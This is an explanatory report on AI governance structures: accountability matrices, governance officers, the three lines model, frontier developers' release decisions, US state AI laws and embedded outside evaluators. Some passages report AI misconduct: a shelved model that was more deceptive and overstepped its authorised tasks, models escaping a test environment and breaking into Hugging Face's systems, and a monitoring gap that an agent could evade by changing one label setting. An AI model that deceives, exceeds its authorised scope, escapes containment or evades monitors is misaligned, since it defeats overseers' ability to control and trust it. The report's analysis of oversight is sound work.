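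An annual review could leave the matrix wrong for months. It would be better to check it after any change that could make it wrong, such as a resignation, a new supplier or a model update. B could add the check to its release checklist, so that the head of product can't approve an update until every row names a current employee who has confirmed the task. When nothing has changed, the check takes a few minutes.

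## Officers, committees and independent reviewers

At company B, the head of product is accountable for releasing the CV-screening tool but also wants to sell it. B may therefore want someone else to set the rules, check that the product team follows them and stop a release if necessary. Companies usually give this work to one or more of five posts and bodies. Titles and powers vary a lot, so the table describes typical arrangements.

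| Post or body | Powers | Reports to | Access to information | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance officer | Writes AI policy, checks that staff follow it, and sometimes approves releases | The chief executive or the head of legal or compliance | What teams submit, plus any records the officer has a right to inspect | Has to answer for compliance but can't delay a product |
| Chief AI officer | Sets AI strategy, controls a budget and often approves projects | The chief executive | Good, because the technical staff often work for this officer | Promotes AI and polices it at the same time |
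| Cross-department committee | Approves risky uses or advises on them | The chief executive or another senior executive | Papers that project teams write for its meetings | Nobody in particular answers for what it decides |
| Board committee | Questions executives and, if its charter allows, halts a release | The full board | Mostly what executives choose to present | Hears about problems too late |
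| Internal audit | Inspects any part of the company and reports, but can't stop a project | The board, usually through its audit committee | A broad right to see records and interview staff | Checks documents because it lacks the skills to test the AI |

### Two kinds of officer

Darapaneni and colleagues describe the AI governance officer as the person a regulator will ask for the company's AI policies. They want this officer to report to the chief executive rather than to the technology department, which keeps the person who writes the rules independent of the people who build them into the software.

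Their proposal is less consistent about who checks whom. In the text, engineers own the technical controls and the records of what AI systems do, and the officer audits both. But in the responsibility matrix, the officer is accountable for the same controls and records. If B copied the matrix, an officer who found a gap in the log would be reporting their own failure. It would be better to make a head of engineering accountable for the log and have the officer check it.

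A chief AI officer usually has more money and technical staff, but a less clear purpose. The US government created many of these posts in March 2024, when the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum requiring federal agencies to appoint one within 60 days. The officers had to promote the use of AI and manage its risks. They could also waive some of the minimum safeguards for a particular system if they gave their reasons in writing and reported the waiver. A new memorandum in April 2025 kept the post but put more emphasis on faster adoption.

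Making one officer responsible for both promoting AI adoption and preventing harm has an advantage, since an officer with a budget can pay for a fix instead of just asking for one. But the officer's superiors will tend to notice only adoption, because it is easier to count than avoided harm. EU data protection law bars a data protection officer from this kind of double role. The AI Act doesn't mention AI governance officers, so they have no such protection unless their employer provides it.

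### Whether a council that only recommends can own a decision

Darapaneni and colleagues also propose a council with members from data, security, privacy, AI governance, technology, legal and business departments, plus one outsider. It would decide how much AI agents may do without human approval, when a person has to review their actions, what triggers an automatic shutdown and how long the company keeps records. It would also hear about every shutdown. They insist that the council must have the power to make decisions, not just recommend them.

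If owning a decision means being accountable for it, they are right almost by definition, since the accountable person is the one who can say yes or no. Suppose B's council advises against releasing an update and the chief executive releases it anyway. The chief executive is then accountable for the release, while the council is accountable only for the quality of its advice.

In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced that Axon would develop such drones anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

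The decision clearly wasn't the board's, but its members had some influence on it by resigning in public. That works only once and requires members with a reputation and an income elsewhere. Seven of the eight members of B's council would be B's employees.

A company can give an advisory council more influence without giving it the final decision. It could require the council to put its recommendations in writing, require any executive who rejects a recommendation to write down why, and send both documents to the board. An executive who expects the board to read the recommendation will probably think harder before rejecting it.

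The power to decide doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the decision either, because a vote by eight people can bring back the problem of many hands. Darapaneni and colleagues make the council as a whole accountable for four of the seven functions in their matrix. Making the chair accountable, and letting the chair block an approval that the other members support, would be clearer.

### The three lines model

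Many banks and other large companies arrange these posts according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, has promoted since 2013. At B it could work like this:

1. The product team manages the tool's risks. Its data scientist tests the rankings for age bias and fixes what the test finds.
2. A separate function oversees the team. The AI governance officer sets the standard for the test, monitors the results and challenges the team when they look wrong.
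3. Internal audit checks whether both have done their work, and reports to the board without going through the executives who run the product.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams are the first line. Functions such as risk management, legal and compliance are the second, and internal audit is the third. He argues that the model could help developers find risks nobody covers, improve their existing risk management, and let the board oversee executives more effectively.

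In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett focuses on the third line, internal audit. He argues that internal auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. He also accepts that they add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practice. He bases his case on reasoning and experience in other industries, and did not test the model at an AI company.

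AI developers may also struggle to assign their safety researchers to one line. A team that designs a model's safeguards and then judges whether they are good enough is in both the first and second lines. The company would need to split the team or have someone else judge the safeguards.

The main objection to the three lines model comes from banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry after the financial crisis and the Libor scandal, reported in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the model had blurred responsibilities, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

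Adding lines can make the people in each one less careful. B's data scientist might run only a quick bias test because the governance officer will review it. The officer might read only the summary because the data scientist has already done the test. The auditor might check only that both have signed, and all three would then have approved the update based on one weak test.

Suppose each of the three lines would miss a fifth of serious faults. If their checks are independent, 0.8% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If the second and third lines only read the first line's report, up to 20% get through.

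So the lines need to do some of their own testing. The governance officer could keep a set of test CVs that the data scientist has never seen, and the auditor could rerun a few old tests from the raw data. This takes more work than reading reports, and a company with twenty employees can't staff three lines. It might do better to give one person outside the product team the power to delay a release, and to pay an outsider to check the tests once a year.

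### Who approves a release at a frontier developer

Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, describe their decision structures in published safety policies.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last rewrote substantially in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

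The committee gained more explicit powers in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the change on the condition that the committee could halt a release even if it was within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so its members don't report to the chief executive.

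The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the chief executive is clearly responsible for the decision. This arrangement can restrain the chief executive only if the committee learns of the group's objections in time.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The officer also received staff reports of possible breaches of the policy and had to tell the board about serious ones. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these details may have changed.

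Requiring a second person to sign off helps if that person has different incentives from the first. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. He probably understood the models far better than most compliance officers could, but he also helped lead the research he had to judge.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 allowed the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after the appropriate corporate governance body had accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. It did not name an executive responsible for that decision.

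These policies mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A model that ranks older job applicants too low could pass every test they require, so an ordinary product or legal review would have to find the problem.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

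The public knows the decision, the official reason and who explained it, but apparently not who made it. Jain might have had the authority to stop the release or might have advised the chief executive to stop it. The Safety and Security Committee might have been involved or only heard about it later.

The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't settle the question. The formal thresholds in its 2025 version concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Deception and overstepping instructions could matter for those risks, but OpenAI may have rejected the model under a separate standard with a different decision-maker.

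The case is decent evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, even one with a planned date. It is weaker evidence that safety staff can overrule commercial staff, because a model that exceeds its authorised tasks is also a bad product. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and only the safety team objected to. OpenAI could make such cases much more informative, without revealing how the model works, by publishing who recommended what, who decided, and whether the board committee reviewed the decision.

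### What outsiders now require

Several laws and commitments now affect how frontier developers organise AI compliance. They differ in whether developers are expected to adopt a particular structure, publish a description or undergo an outside check.

| Instrument | What the developer must do internally | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of systemic risks | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Voluntary |
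| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and protect whistleblowers | None compulsory, but the framework must cover the use of third parties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Oversight by the state | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | Independent audit every year from 2028 | In force from the start of 2027 |
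| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026 | Hire outside auditors by the same date | Voluntary |

The EU code comes closest to requiring the three lines model. It suggests that a board committee or independent council provide oversight, and that executives such as the head of research own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives, and a head of internal audit could provide assurance. The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for the research or products that create the risk. A developer that gave the monitoring role to its head of research would struggle to argue that it followed the code. Anthropic's choice of officer in 2024 comes close to that arrangement.

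California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance in a framework but leaves them to design it. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that writes "the safety officer must approve every release" has to follow that rule. The penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vague.

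The California law is also meant to get information to the board. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This would help with the typical failure of a board committee, if employees trust the system enough to use it.

New York's law is similar, and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. To meet the 72-hour deadline, a developer must already have decided who judges whether something is a critical incident and who may send the report. The deadline may therefore clarify responsibilities more than a general duty to have good governance would.

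Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the section that requires the framework, under a provision quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Like a management certificate, such an audit can't show that the company's own rules are strict enough, but the framework is public, so outsiders can criticise it.

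The White House commitments have the nearest deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and may have to renegotiate what the auditors check. Four weeks is also little time to build a safety team from nothing, though at least Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have one.

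The company pays the fines under the state laws, and nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House commitments. The British regime for senior managers in banks lets a regulator fine the individual in charge, but none of these instruments does.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly through the same kind of access that customers have. Testing this way shows what a model can do, but not whether the developer's own monitoring works or whether anyone reads the alerts. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents.

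METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the attacks revealed that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting that controlled the label. An auditor would not have found this flaw by reading the monitoring policy.

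In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

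Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

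On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each on a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concerns whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of the METR and Goodfire projects.

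| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can say whether redactions affected its findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, data and researchers | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
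| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

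The biggest difference is who chooses what to examine. METR's team at Anthropic can look around much as an employee would, which makes it more likely to find problems nobody had thought of. At OpenAI, evaluators work within an agreed scope. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

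OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements don't fulfil this pledge, although he welcomes them and thinks they may well satisfy the White House Accord. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work than independent assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. The criticism seems fair for the first phase, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

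A reviewer with broad access may still be unable to publish the evidence it sees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

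That right is valuable because it lets readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would interest its rivals. But Anthropic could also give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic can tell whether it has.

According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that colleagues routinely ignore an alert, but OpenAI won't confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an engineer's account may be the only evidence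 of how people use a system in practice.

The terms are still better than they were. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's earlier contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treated the contract terms as confidential. The four developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise approved which non-public information METR could disclose. But the newer agreements let evaluators describe the restrictions on them, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding unnoticed.

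Some delay before publication is reasonable, because people can use a report on a weakness in a monitoring system to evade it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. But the delay needs a limit, or a developer could postpone a report until after the release it concerns.

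Money and career prospects could also influence the evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Anthropic says in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Charnock and colleagues recommend rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they assessed. The waiting period would be a burden in a field with so few experts, many of whom could earn far more at the developers.

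Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with the inspectors whom US regulators station at nuclear plants and the largest banks. The comparison works for access but not for authority, because the inspectors work for agencies that can order changes or shut a plant down. METR and the other evaluators are there at the developer's invitation, and the developer can release a model against their advice.

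Someone inside the company must therefore be responsible for responding to the reviewers' findings. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already includes part of this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. This would give a committee that can halt releases information that OpenAI's executives did not select.

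## Ways of bringing compliance into the development team

Outside evaluators and board committees can find that a log is missing, but developers have to build it. Researchers have proposed several ways to make compliance work part of a development team's routine. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried one of them, a workshop, at the startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer, and then tracked what happened to some of the requirements.

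### From legal text to ticket

Eight people took part in the workshop in November 2025: three AI engineers, four other software developers and a product owner. It lasted 90 minutes, the most the company's leaders would pay for. Jarvers fitted it into a two-day planning session the company had already scheduled, so nobody had to set aside a separate day for compliance.

The route from the law to the developers' task list had five steps:

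1. Preparation: After the researchers had drawn up their list of 14 requirements, Jarvers went through it with the chief technology officer to fit it to the company's products.
2. Presentation: Jarvers explained the Act and the requirements to the team.
3. Assessment: Three small groups each took two of the six headings. For every requirement they wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed, and how the team might comply.
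4. Prioritisation: The whole team placed the resulting proposals on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed.
5. Post-processing: The researchers turned the proposals into specific actions and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. The actions became tickets in Jira, the tracker that the developers used for all their other work.

### Who benefits from a requirement

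Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted, some described what they already did, and some looked to them like paperwork. The researchers followed one example of each for eight weeks.

| Developers' view | Example | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| We want this anyway | Logging | Two developers set up Langfuse | About 32 person-hours |
| We already do this | Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | A check of the chatbot's name, icon and opening message, and a file recording the result | About 2 hours |
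| This is paperwork | Technical documentation | Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them | About 8 hours |

Formal risk management also counted as paperwork. A few requirements, such as robustness, fell between categories because the team had some measures in place and wanted more.

During the workshop, participants started to ask who benefits from each requirement, and the answer largely predicted the requirement's position on the chart. They rated proposals that helped users or developers as high-impact. They thought technical documentation and formal risk management mainly helped auditors and regulators, and placed both in the low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit".

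Data governance ended up there too, but for a different reason. The startup uses other companies' models and does not train its own, so the developers couldn't tell what the rules on data required of them. Uncertainty also made the documentation less attractive. Twenty months after the Act became law, the Commission had still not published the simplified form it was supposed to provide for small companies, so anything the startup wrote might have needed rewriting. Clearer guidance would help with both problems.

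A manager can sometimes show developers that compliance work also helps their own team. At company B, a dated record of each age-bias test helps the next data scientist as well as the auditor. But this won't always persuade developers. Those at the startup knew that technical documentation might help new colleagues and still thought it wasn't worth the effort. Some requirements exist to protect people outside the company, who can't simply take its word that the product is safe.

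The chart is also a poor guide to legal priority. The startup could put off the work in the "Money Pit" because its products were not high-risk. B could not put off that work, because risk management and technical documentation are compulsory for its CV-screening tool.

The developers had little time even for the popular logging requirement. When they ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a customer was waiting for something else. They finished in time, but the log shows only which customer organisation used the system, whereas the Act requires certain high-risk systems to record the person who verified a result. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos therefore describe the requirement as only partly met. A log that is good enough for debugging may not satisfy the Act, so somebody still has to check it against the Act's requirements.

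### How much the workshop changed

Some participants came away with a better opinion of compliance. One wrote that they now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another had not realised how much the company's interests overlapped with the law. When the researchers asked how developers should take part in implementing new requirements, four wanted to decide jointly with the governance officer, two wanted to be involved in the implementation, and none wanted only to be informed.

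However, seven of the eight agreed after the workshop that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. This is consistent with the change in attitude, since people can see the point of a task and still have no time for it. The developers also did not become experts on the Act. The workshop shared the tasks among more people but left final responsibility for compliance with the governance officer, which is probably the right division for a company of this size.

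The evidence for the change in attitude is weak. Jarvers designed and led the workshop and had a professional interest in its success. Participants put their names on the survey and completed it before they left, so they had some reason to give a colleague favourable answers. The survey contained the same eight statements about governance before and after the workshop, but the evidence for a change comes from written comments, not a comparison of the scores. As precautions, an outsider helped run the session and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no ties to the company, reviewed the work every week.

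The tickets are better evidence, because they led to real work. But there was no comparison group, and the developers had wanted a tool like Langfuse anyway. A company with several teams could give some of them a workshop and others a finished list of tickets, then see which teams completed more of the work. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The startup was unusually well prepared, with a governance officer and leaders who had chosen to start early. At a company without either, the same 90-minute workshop might produce a list that nobody uses.

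### Guidelines for agile teams

B may retrain its tool every few weeks, but a workshop happens only once. Schrader and colleagues wrote guidelines for agile teams, which develop software in short cycles called sprints. The guidelines add compliance to routines these teams already have, without creating a new compliance role.

The researchers rated all 113 articles of the Act for their technical, legal and organisational relevance to a team. They kept the articles that scored high on at least one of these, matched them to known problems of agile teams that work with AI, and derived 12 guidelines.

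| Existing routine | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|
| Working agreement (the team's own rules) | Who is responsible for which duties under the Act |
| Definition of done (a checklist for finished work) | Data checks, a record of how AI influenced the work, and evidence of compliance |
| Backlog refinement (preparing future tasks) | Data quality and new AI risks |
| Sprint review (presenting finished work) | Human review of AI outputs |
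| Retrospective (discussing how the team works) | AI risks and changes in regulation |

B's definition of done could require the data scientist to repeat the check of applicants' ages before any change to the training data counts as finished. This would address the step most likely to have no owner, because every change would prompt a reminder.

Eleven practitioners rated each guideline from 1 to 5 for how understandable, relevant and feasible it was, then gave interviews of about half an hour. Most median ratings were 4. Regular human review of AI outputs scored highest, with a median of 5 on all three criteria. Recording how AI had influenced the team's work scored only 3 for feasibility and received the study's single "strongly disagree", from a participant concerned about the effort.

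Using retrospectives to discuss changes in regulation received a median score of 3 for both relevance and feasibility. One interviewee, a head of digital solutions, wanted the organisation to coordinate such topics instead, and an engineering manager was reluctant to add another subject to a crowded meeting. Retrospectives are better suited to questions such as why the team did not update its documentation.

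These ratings reflect participants' opinions of the guidelines, which no team had tried. Most of the participants were coaches, managers or consultants. One was a software developer, but Schrader and colleagues state that the sample had no pure developers, data scientists or compliance staff, so the people who would do most of the work had little input.

No legal expert checked the guidelines either. One guideline advises teams to deploy AI systems in "sandbox environments" first and cites Article 57 of the Act, but that article is about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision. A team could easily think that its ordinary test environment was enough. Schrader and colleagues sensibly advise companies to have their lawyers review the guidelines before using them.

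Participants expected the guidelines to be easiest to adopt for teams that already used these meetings and checklists properly. Teams with weak routines would have to fix those first, so the guidelines may be least useful to teams whose compliance work is most disorganised.

### Compliance champions

The same engineering manager suggested appointing AI champions to coordinate compliance within teams. Developers may be more willing to ask a colleague than a lawyer, and a champion who knows the code can notice legal questions that the legal department would otherwise not hear about.

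The closest evidence comes from privacy. For a 2021 study, Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 privacy champions in North America, Europe and Asia, according to *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022). According to the summary in *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026), the champions often struggled with a negative attitude to privacy, competing priorities and a lack of tools. They relied on informal conversations and on managers who would speak up for privacy. The interviews are good evidence of what the job is like, but they can't show whether teams with a champion comply better than teams without one.

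*Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) recommends privacy champions, dedicated time for privacy, and formal policies that champions can cite in an argument. It also warns that champions may leave a company that treats privacy badly. The company would then lose their expertise when it most needed someone to object.

AI compliance champions would face the same shortage of time and authority that Wang and Groth heard about. *SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible innovation, would let ethics champions escalate concerns without fear of retaliation. B could give its champion a fixed number of hours a week, a deputy, and direct access to someone who can delay a release. Without these, appointing a champion might make things worse, because the other engineers could assume the champion was dealing with compliance and stop thinking about it.

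### Lawyers, automated checks and rewards

Companies could also bring lawyers into the team, automate some of the checks, or reward people for compliance. Each option addresses a different problem, and each can lead to performative compliance in its own way.

| Option | Problem it could solve | How it could become performative |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers working with the team | Engineers miss legal questions or misread the law | A lawyer approves the first design and nobody asks again when it changes |
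| Automated checks | People forget routine checks or skip them under pressure | The team chooses a pass mark that its product already meets |
| Compliance goals in performance reviews | People gain nothing from doing the work | Employees produce whatever the company counts |

### Lawyers working with the team

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes five people who worked out together what the AI Act required of a system that supports clinical decisions. Two had engineering backgrounds and came from the company developing the system, two were experts on the Act from a research institute, and a professor acted as an external auditor. One of the experts had been an appeals court judge, and both had assisted their government during the negotiations on the Act. Few companies could assemble a team like that for each product.

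The method in *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) takes less of the lawyers' time. Lawyers received descriptions of cases involving medical AI tools, wrote memos on them and gave interviews. The researchers turned the lawyers' reasoning into flowcharts and marked where it connected with a tool's design. B could do this once for a complaint by a rejected applicant, and its engineers could then consult the flowchart whenever they changed the ranking.

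Both projects show that lawyers and engineers can work this way, but neither is evidence that it produces more compliant software than the usual arrangement. In the laboratory study of 30 developers, which is closer to a proper test, access to privacy experts made little difference. *Sorry for bugging you so much* reports that developers ranked privacy below functionality and security even when they recognised a violation. It suggests that project managers should encourage developers to talk to the experts and the experts should avoid legal jargon. A lawyer who attends the team's planning meeting every two weeks might therefore be more useful than one who waits for questions, because developers would not have to decide whether a question was worth bothering a lawyer with.

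### Automated checks in the build process

Most software companies already run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, and they can add compliance checks that block a release. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 such checks, mainly for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. One compares the documents a chatbot draws on with those it used at its last risk assessment, and requires a new assessment if they have changed.

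Some checks need a number that the law doesn't supply. The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example, so Paul and Nandy calculate the share of attacks that a system must withstand:

required rate = the higher of (minimum for the field) and (documented rate − allowed drop)

Suppose B documents that the CV-screening tool resists 95% of attempts to manipulate it with instructions hidden in a CV. If B allows a drop of 3 percentage points and the minimum for the field is 90%, the tool must resist at least 92%. If the documented rate were 91%, the 90% minimum would apply instead of 88%. The system stores these numbers with their sources, so an auditor can dispute B's choices.

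Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems that companies were using. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. The checks found all eight problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand, and took 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures, so the software mostly automated collecting evidence and left the judgement to humans. One of the eight problems was that updates to the chatbot's documents had raised its rate of false statements from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed the risks.

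This is promising, but Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and they tested their own framework against their own reading of the Act. They do not report whether they wrote the checks before they saw the manual audit's findings. The 18 hours also seem to exclude the time spent writing the checks, though a company could reuse most of them.

The checks leave out organisational duties, including quality management, and depend on someone having already decided whether the system is high-risk. Paul and Nandy themselves name "misplaced confidence" as the main danger, because a pass means only that the system met the conditions someone chose to encode.

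*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to build responsible AI into machine-learning operations. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them over long periods in real use. Badly tuned monitoring can produce so many alarms, with so little guidance on what to do, that teams ignore it or switch it off. One of the studies examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explainability, and found that developers rarely logged the resulting measurements.

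Nirujan and colleagues also found that it is often unclear who should define, implement and maintain the requirements that such tools enforce. Automation can therefore shift the question of ownership to the tools without resolving it. If B's age check starts failing because a colleague renamed a column in the data, somebody has to repair it, and a team facing a deadline may turn it off instead because that is quicker.

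Online compliance checkers are a different kind of tool. A company enters details of its AI system, and the checker lists the duties that apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them, using test cases that included a provider of CV-screening software. Ten of the 12 covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four covered the logging rule. Of the eight that used questionnaires, only four identified the user's role, such as provider or deployer, in their reports. B could therefore learn that its tool is high-risk without learning that it needs a log. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance" and recommend the checkers only for initial orientation.

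AI assistants could do better, but they vary a lot. One chatbot in that study wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on an older model, but correctly classified the system as high-risk when it used a newer one. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a gap of about 30 percentage points between the best and worst assistants in a 2026 contest on questions about the Act. Almost all the answers sounded professional, so a company can't judge an assistant by its tone. Some of the assistants may already be good enough to use with little adjustment. The practitioners whom Lai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed liked the idea of using AI to match legal duties to requirements and organise evidence, but had strong concerns about automating the whole process.

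### Compliance goals in performance reviews

More knowledge and better tools won't help much if people lose out by using them. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, identifies a lack of incentives as a major obstacle to responsible use. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". If B's product owner gets a bonus for new features and nothing for a working log, they will tend to put off work on the log.

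Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards work, though it concerns security. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger et al., 2026) studied 84 software engineering students in 14 teams. Some teams could earn bonus points by reducing the number of problems that automatic scanners found per line of code. The other teams' grading was identical except that it did not reward this. The rewarded teams had significantly fewer problems per line at the end (p = 0.034). The amount of code grew similarly in both groups, so the rewarded teams did not achieve this by padding their programs.

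Students on a course may respond differently from employees, and 14 teams is a small sample. Security flaws are also easier to count than most compliance work, because a scanner can find an unsafe line of code but can't easily check whether B's risk assessment is honest. Rass and colleagues rewarded whole teams, partly because they could not reliably tell who had fixed what and partly to avoid competition between teammates. Both reasons count against putting such targets into individual performance reviews.

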